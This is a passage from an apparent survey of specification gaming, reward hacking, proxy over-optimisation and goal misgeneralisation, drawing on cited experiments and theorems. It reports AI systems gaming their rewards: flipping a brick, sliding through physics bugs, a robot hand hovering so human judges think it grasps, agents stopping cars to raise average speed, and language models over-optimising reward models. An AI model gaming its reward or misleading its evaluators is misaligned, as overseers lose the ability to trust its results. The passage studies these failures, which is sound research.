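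A recent experiment shows the same limit in a trained agent. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. In tests on 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered no dirt to the bin, while one that always used the bin scored 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 patches. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward plus a potential-based bonus for approaching the dirt and the bin. It ended up covering two patches and delivering none. The bonus did not cause this, since the sensor already rewarded using a rug as much as using the bin, and the rug took less work.

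Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but any added bonus that does not come from a potential can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a bonus safely. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much each action is worth. Wiewiora (2011) explains that such a learner makes the same updates with a potential-based bonus as it would if it started with the potential in its estimates, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

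Designers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. One reason may be that designing a useful potential requires already knowing roughly what the solution is. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the best return achievable from it, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

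### The brick with its bottom in the air

The robot arm that flipped a red brick instead of stacking it came from Popov's project. The arm earned an intermediate reward for grasping when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the paper says is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true of the brick as a whole but not of every point on it. At one stage of designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues measured the height of the wrong point, the brick's bottom face. The arm could raise that face by flipping the brick over, which is much easier than lifting it.

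The designers had in mind only outcomes in which the brick stayed the right way up, and for those, height was a reasonable sign of success. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller description would have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are obvious once we have seen the flipped brick, but people leave them out because they would never think of breaking them. A learning algorithm tries movements whether or not people would consider them sensible.

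Popov and colleagues found another failure in which every component of the reward measured what it should. Their robot arm held the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. An arm that has rarely completed a stack has many examples of losing reward by letting go, and few of the reward that can follow. Their general remedy for hard tasks was to start episodes at random points along successful attempts. The arm then sometimes had only the last movement left to learn, and a reward for the finished stack alone was enough. This removes the need for intermediate rewards and the chance of getting them wrong, but someone must first supply the successful attempts.

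### The walker that slid

In 2019 the YouTube programmer Code Bullet tried to teach a simulated two-legged figure to walk. Krakovna and colleagues report that it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples*, Krakovna's list of such cases, explains that the physics engine, Box2D, let one leg pass into the other, and the overlap produced "phantom forces" that pushed the figure along. Under any score based on distance covered, this sliding would do as well as walking, or better if it was faster and the figure never fell.

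A distance score would have been sensible for a real robot, whose legs cannot pass through each other. The mistake was in the simulated physics, so the natural repair is to fix that and keep the score. An earlier case on the list, from 1998, had the same cause. Researchers used simulated evolution, which keeps and varies the best-scoring programs, to produce a program for landing aircraft. The program applied forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator recorded them as zero, so the landing received a perfect score.

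Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant even though the real world has no bugs in its physics, because the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. Their hypothetical example is a traffic management system whose designers assume, without writing it down, that the routing software has no security holes. A sufficiently capable agent might find that this assumption is false. The comparison is sound but limited. An agent that learns from real traffic is less likely to find a hole by accident, because it cannot try absurd actions millions of times without consequences, as a simulated walker can.

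### The hand in front of the camera

Because writing down every condition is so hard, a designer could ask people to judge the behaviour instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works on tasks for which nobody has a good formula. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. OpenAI's post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flips were much less elegant.

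The same post reports a failure with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from a flat video image, and the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The judges preferred these clips, so the reward model learned to give them high scores, and training made the behaviour more common. Hovering in the right place was much easier than grasping and earned the same approval. The robot could learn this without any idea that judges existed, although people often say that it learned to trick them.

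OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth. More comparisons from the old view would not have helped. The method allowed for human error by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, but a misleading camera angle pushes the answers in the same direction every time, so the errors don't cancel out over many comparisons as random ones do.

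A failure in the video game Pong had a different cause. Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, then let the agent learn from a fixed reward model. In some runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons were all correct, because they came from a program that read the true game score. But they covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so the reward model learned only part of what mattered. Fresh comparisons were the right remedy in this case, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback should continue throughout training.

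### Whether every goal can be written as a reward

In all these cases, a better reward or a better simulator would have fixed the problem. Rewarding the boat only for finishing, for example, would make racing its best policy. Some goals may be harder to express, which would count against Sutton's reward hypothesis that maximising a single number can capture any goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

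"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021) considers three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north should be as good as always going south, east or west, and all four should be better than any mixture, but no reward for individual moves can produce this result.

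Another of their examples has a very simple proof. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. Its owner wants one turn each way, in either order. The reward can pay l₁ or r₁ for a left or right turn at the first junction, and l₂ or r₂ at the second. Without discounting, the four routes earn:

- left, right (acceptable): l₁ + r₂
- right, left (acceptable): r₁ + l₂
- left, left (unacceptable): l₁ + l₂
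- right, right (unacceptable): r₁ + r₂

The two acceptable routes earn l₁ + r₁ + l₂ + r₂ between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable route earns 10, the unacceptable ones also average 10, so at least one of them earns at least as much as the routes the owner wants. Discounting does not change this, because it only shrinks the rewards at the second junction.

The robot's owner can solve this by including the first turn in the state, so that the robot can be rewarded at the second junction for whichever turn differs from the first. Many apparent limits of reward come from how the situation is described, and the designer can often add to that description. However, an agent that must take its whole history into account has far more situations to learn about.

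Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small, fully known environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. This shows that such tasks are not rare, but it does not show how often people want one, because a random set of policies is unlikely to match anything a person would ask for. More important for designers, they also showed that several environments can each have a reward that expresses a task even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even for a perfectly clear goal.

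Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
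2. Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step and lies between 0 and 1.

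The robot at the junctions violates the fifth condition, because its first turn reverses which second turn is better. Goals with a hard limit can violate the third and fourth. For example, a taxi firm may want the fastest service whose expected energy use stays under a cap. A fast plan that exceeds the cap is worse than a slow one that stays under it. But if the firm mixes each plan with one that uses very little energy, both mixtures may fall under the cap, in which case the mixture with the fast plan is better. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies goals with several objectives and goals that depend on risk, and derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express an ordering of policies.

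The firm could replace its cap with a fixed penalty for each unit of energy the taxi uses, which an ordinary reward can include. The penalty would have to be tuned to the city. Even then, the result would differ from what the firm asked for, so the written reward would miss the goal even though the designer had forgotten nothing.

### What the collected cases can show

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and submissions. In one from the early 1980s, a program called Eurisko won a naval war game two years running, at one point by spending its budget on a huge number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves. In another, a program that repairs faulty software had to make a sorting routine produce sorted output. It made the routine output an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a third, the owner of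 a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its bumpers hit something. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

These cases span different decades, tasks and kinds of algorithm, and many come from simulated evolution rather than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the problem does not depend on one technique. Any method that searches widely for high scores can find ways to score highly that its designer did not intend. The variety also makes it less likely that careful designers could avoid the problem by memorising a few known mistakes.

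The list cannot show how often specification gaming happens because it leaves out training runs in which the reward worked as intended. People submit the cases they notice, and a boat on fire is easier to notice and more appealing to report than an agent that is slightly too cautious. A few dozen striking examples could come from a problem that affects most projects or very few. Osei makes a related complaint that most of the evidence consists of cases people discovered after the fact, with few controlled experiments.

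AlphaGo found its 37th move against Lee Sedol through the same kind of search that led the boat to the lagoon. Both agents tried options that people would have ignored and kept those that led to more reward. The faults described above are unlikely in Go because its rules define exactly who has won, so AlphaGo's designers needed no intermediate rewards or human judge, and because the simulated game was identical to the real one. Even in Go, the way a program is set up can cause such faults. Krakovna's list includes a later attempt to rebuild AlphaGo in which the agent learned to pass forever when passing was allowed.

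## What happens to the true goal when a proxy is optimised

Nearly every reward function is a proxy, yet many agents trained on proxies do useful work. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This fits the boat in the lagoon, but it doesn't let us predict when a proxy will fail or how badly. Several researchers have tried to make the law precise by comparing a proxy with a "true" reward that scores the intended goal correctly. Designers rarely have a true reward, but theorists can assume one and experimenters can build one into a small test environment.

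### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

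Suppose a robot can clean an attic and a kitchen. Its owner values a clean attic at 1 and a clean kitchen at 2, but the proxy assigns 1 to each.

| Plan | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean both | 2 | 3 |

The proxy gives the attic and the kitchen the same value, but no switch between these four plans raises the proxy and lowers the true return, so the pair is unhackable.

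The same two rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the kitchen 80% of the time and never cleans the attic has a proxy return of 0.8 and a true return of 1.6. Switching to cleaning the attic every time raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically).

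The reason is that return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If F(s, a) is the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s, then

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

For the robot, let x and y be the probabilities that it cleans the attic and the kitchen. The proxy return is x + y and the true return is x + 2y. Stochastic policies fill the whole square of possible values of x and y. From the middle of the square, the robot can raise x by 0.15 and lower y by 0.1, which adds 0.05 to the proxy return and takes 0.05 off the true one. Nearer the edge, a smaller step in the same direction also raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. A step like this exists whenever the two rewards weight the visits in different proportions. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, does not rule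 out such steps, because these policies also fill a small region with room to move in every direction.

A finite set of policies has gaps between them, so the designer can change the proxy somewhat without changing how it ranks them. The four fixed plans are the corners of the square. As the designer shifts the proxy's weights from (1, 2) towards (1, 1), no two corners tie until the weights reach (1, 1), and none swap places until the weights move past it. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only preserve the order, reverse it or tie all the policies.

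This guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer may not have picked it. With three equally valuable rooms, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even over fixed plans, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for faulty simulators, such as the one that let the walker slide. Over a large set of policies, a simulator that ranks policies differently from reality will almost inevitably rank some pair the wrong way round. For simulators, even a finite set of policies brings no general guarantee.

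However, hackability is a weak property. The cleaning robot that maximises x + y ends up cleaning both rooms, which is the best outcome for its owner, even if training passes through a bad exchange on the way. The definition also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and true returns. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low proxy return and a high true one by solving climate change instead, but it is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. According to the paper itself, hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that it leaves open whether the trained policy does well or badly.

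*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one that depends on a reference policy, such as the agent before training. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. The cleaning robot's proxy is safe by this standard. However, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the two rewards may differ without limit in situations the reference policy never reaches, and that strong optimisation may lead an agent into those situations.

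### Proxies that leave something out

The cleaning robot did no harm because it had time for both rooms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when the things a person values compete for resources and the proxy omits some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person always prefers more of each.
- Every attribute draws on a common limit, so once the limit binds, raising one means lowering another.
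- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot improves the proxy step by step until it is as high as the limit allows.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still lower it slightly to raise a rewarded attribute, so the state would not be final.

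Their main theorem adds a condition on trade-offs. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or bad, as happens when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or requires giving up more of the others. If this condition is met and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, true utility eventually falls below any given level. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation.

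Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can go below zero. Utility starts at 16. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement, and the system shifts resources to them evenly. When all four attributes reach 5, utility is 20, the best possible. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise to about 14, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero and utility has fallen to about 14.

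The example also shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. With a floor at zero, the owner ends up only 2 points below the starting utility. If all four attributes had started at 2, for a utility of 8, the incomplete proxy would have left the owner much better off. The loss is unlimited only if an omitted attribute can become terrible and the robot gains something by making it so. If attributes don't compete, as with a robot that has time for every room, the robot has no reason to lower the omitted ones. For a case where the condition on trade-offs fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

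It also helps if the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed, because each gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But the recommender starts at its resource limit, so it could not improve anything while holding diversity and well-being at 7. The person can also keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not block the replacement. If the robot may waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and only switching it off at once would guarantee safety.

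A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its goal. Reaching the goal pays a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy also pays M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, and a round trip takes 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal earns roughly M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20. An agent that maximises average reward therefore stays there for ever, even though the proxy pays 20 times as much for reaching the goal as for a step in the intermediate state.

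### Why the true reward often rises first

The recommender's utility rose before it fell, which makes a bad proxy hard to recognise early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

If the cleaning robot's battery lasts for only one room a day, x + y cannot exceed 1. The true return is still x + 2y, but the proxy now reverses the weights and is 2x + y. The robot starts by cleaning nothing, and training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two attic days for every kitchen day. Both returns rise until the robot cleans the attic two days in three and the kitchen one day in three, when the proxy return is 1.67 and the true return is 1.33. The battery allows no more cleaning, so the proxy can then rise only if the robot replaces kitchen days with attic days. When it cleans only the attic,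 the proxy return has risen to 2 and the true return has fallen to 1.

The possible visit counts in any finite environment form a solid shape with flat faces, like this triangle but usually in many more dimensions. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the shape improves on both at first. Each time it reaches a face it has to turn, and the new direction may be one that lowers the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is small, but the risk grows with further optimisation because the turns become sharper.

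Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped ones. In each run, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This shows that the effect can occur without a clever agent or an unusual environment. The percentage does not carry over to real projects, where designers don't choose rewards at random but environments offer many more ways to go wrong.

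They also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, training can end before any true reward within that angle would start to fall. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule stops training when any possible true reward might fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

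### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a faulty proxy leads to worse results when the agent is more capable. They built nine proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them by a true reward that the agents never received. Depending on the task, the largest agent had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

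| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
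| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the joining cars instead. The motorway traffic, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to slow down, so average speed went up. Average commuting time also went up, because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

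Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen the agent merge sensibly, and the proxy would have seemed to work. They would not have predicted the stopped cars by extending the trend, because stopping was a different strategy, not a slightly worse version of merging.

Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In another traffic test, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly the same. In Riverraid, longer training under the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

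Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so five failures in nine is not a general failure rate. The insulin case is also debatable, because the larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, and count as misaligned only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the "penalty for shooting" case, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents flew more skilfully, passed more checkpoints and scored higher. Greater capability therefore made several faulty proxies more harmful, but it helped where doing well on the proxy required the same skills as the true task.

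### Over-optimising a reward model

Language-model training often uses a learned reward model as its proxy. Measuring the damage to the true goal with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

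They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far either method moves the answers from the original distribution, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

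Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The fitted values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, where the gold score is 2.5. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, where the gold score is about 1.4.

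For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert these distances into numbers of samples. The table uses α = 1 and two values of β, chosen for illustration.

| Samples n | d | Gold score, β = 0.1 | Gold score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

With β = 0.1, the peak lies at about 200 billion samples per question. Nobody would draw that many, so in practice optimising the proxy would bring diminishing gains but no loss. With β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, which a developer could easily draw. Both curves eventually turn down, but a developer can only know whether this will happen at a practical number of samples by measuring the coefficients.

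Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More training comparisons generally helped, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxy was little better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one of 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger agents often did more damage. Gao and colleagues compared only two language model sizes, however, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

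Methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from such methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Why some errors do more harm than others

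Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If an answer scores 4 points above average, its quality is on average 2 points above average, and error accounts for the other 2 points. A higher proxy score therefore still predicts a better answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

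Independent errors can be more damaging if extreme ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, whose extremes are very rare, with heavy-tailed ones. When errors are heavy-tailed, an answer with an extremely high score is probably an ordinary answer with an unusually large error. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with answers no better than the original model's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier.

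A penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that when the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, a shift with an arbitrarily small KL divergence can produce an arbitrarily large average score. The policy only has to give slightly more probability to a few answers with enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so this failure may not affect those models. They warn that future sources of reward could be different, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

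### How much optimisation the information supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A model that stays very close to its starting point cannot use all the information in the comparisons, while one that moves further than log M supports is fitting distinctions that the data never contained and risks over-optimising. A developer should therefore increase K only as fast as the logarithm of M, which grows slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 25%.

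Aouad and colleagues proved the rule for a simplified model in which answer qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution. They then tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to pick the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the test hardly separates the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. This is strong evidence for some kind of logarithmic growth, at least with a model in place of human judges.

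In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply a similar argument to agents that act in the world. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a perfectly capable agent to optimise it safely. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy whose outcomes have the highest proxy reward. They call a result catastrophic if it is clearly worse than that of an untrained policy, which typically achieves nothing but breaks little.

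Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance the agent could have of bringing about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify a safe one for every case. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on the true-reward scale, while an agent that optimises an arbitrary reward would get about 0.01. The rarity factor is then about 2.3 bits. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, if p is one in a million, which is no obstacle, but at least 290 terabytes or so if p is one in 10¹⁵.

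The conclusion therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real task. The basic theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that p may remain tiny for whole groups. But the groups are still independent of one another, whereas a person who dislikes blackouts will usually dislike explosions too. The central question is how well learned rewards generalise across very different outcomes, and the theorem assumes that they generalise poorly. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which states that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than no training at all, however little information the designer can give.

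### Whether a given proxy will fail in use

A developer could accept every theorem above and still reasonably doubt that a particular product will suffer. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where optimisation eventually leads, but a real system may stop long before that point. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

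The objection is right about what the theorems prove. They show that a proxy, however closely it resembles the true goal, is safe to optimise over all policies only if it ranks those policies exactly as the true goal does. They don't show how likely harm is. In the experiments, true scores did fall at amounts of optimisation that researchers can easily reach, but the experimenters had built the proxies or drawn them at random.

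To predict whether a particular proxy will fail, a developer needs some independent measure of the true goal, even one that is practical only for a sample of cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the expected gain in true reward. The formula requires only answers from the original model, scored by both the proxy and the independent measure, so a developer can compare several proxies without training on any of them. However, a sample will tend to miss answers that the original model almost never gives, and strong optimisation may make those answers common.

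Another approach is to watch the two scores during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between them over a moving window. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. However, correlation alone can miss a fall in true reward. Pan and colleagues computed it over 30 episodes of the same agent and found it clearly positive in most of their tasks, including some in which the larger agents' true reward had fallen. This can happen because an agent may score well on both measures in easy episodes and badly on both in hard ones, even if its average true score is lower than its predecessor's. Comparing the average true scores of successive agents would reveal the decline. *Better Call Reward* also uses a measure of this kind, comparing how much each score has gained since training began.

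The most direct evidence would be a curve like those of Gao and colleagues, measured on the actual product. The developer would keep optimising a test copy past the planned stopping point and measure the true score at each stage. If the true score is still rising well beyond that point, the proxy is probably good enough for this use. Because of the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found, the developer would have to repeat the test for each more capable model and each new setting. For a goal such as a sound thirty-year city plan, the true score may not exist until long after the decision to deploy.

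## Agents trained on a correct reward that pursue the wrong goal

An agent trained only on the true reward can still end up with the wrong goal, because two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. The robot that learned to carry cups to white surfaces earned a correct reward for every delivery.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. For example, an agent might play a video game expertly but run past the prize it was trained to reach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations in agents built from neural networks. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, such as when it cannot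 play a game after someone changes the picture's contrast.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can steer towards very bad outcomes, rather than just cause accidents as an incompetent agent might. The usual remedies for incompetence may also make this problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A better model would make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but it would also help the agent pursue its goal more effectively if that goal is wrong.

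### Telling a goal from a fixed habit

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some goal R. The other is that it was a "device", a fixed policy d with no goal, such as "turn left at every wall". Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

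p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under a model of agents that pursue goals, p_agt(τ), than under a model of devices that simply map inputs to outputs, p_dev(τ). The goals it is most likely to be pursuing are the reward functions R with the largest p(τ | R) · η(R), where p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and η(R) is the prior probability of R.

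Suppose a robot follows the only route, ten steps long, to a corner of a maze. The maze has 100 squares, each equally likely to be the robot's goal, and a robot with a goal takes each correct step with probability 0.9. The corner alone contributes 0.9¹⁰ / 100, or about 0.0035, to p_agt. If the only device considered moves in one of four directions at random, p_dev is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the goal is by far the better explanation. However, if the route is a straight corridor to the right, the device "always move right" predicts every step. The result therefore depends on which devices the comparison includes.

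Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns show negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
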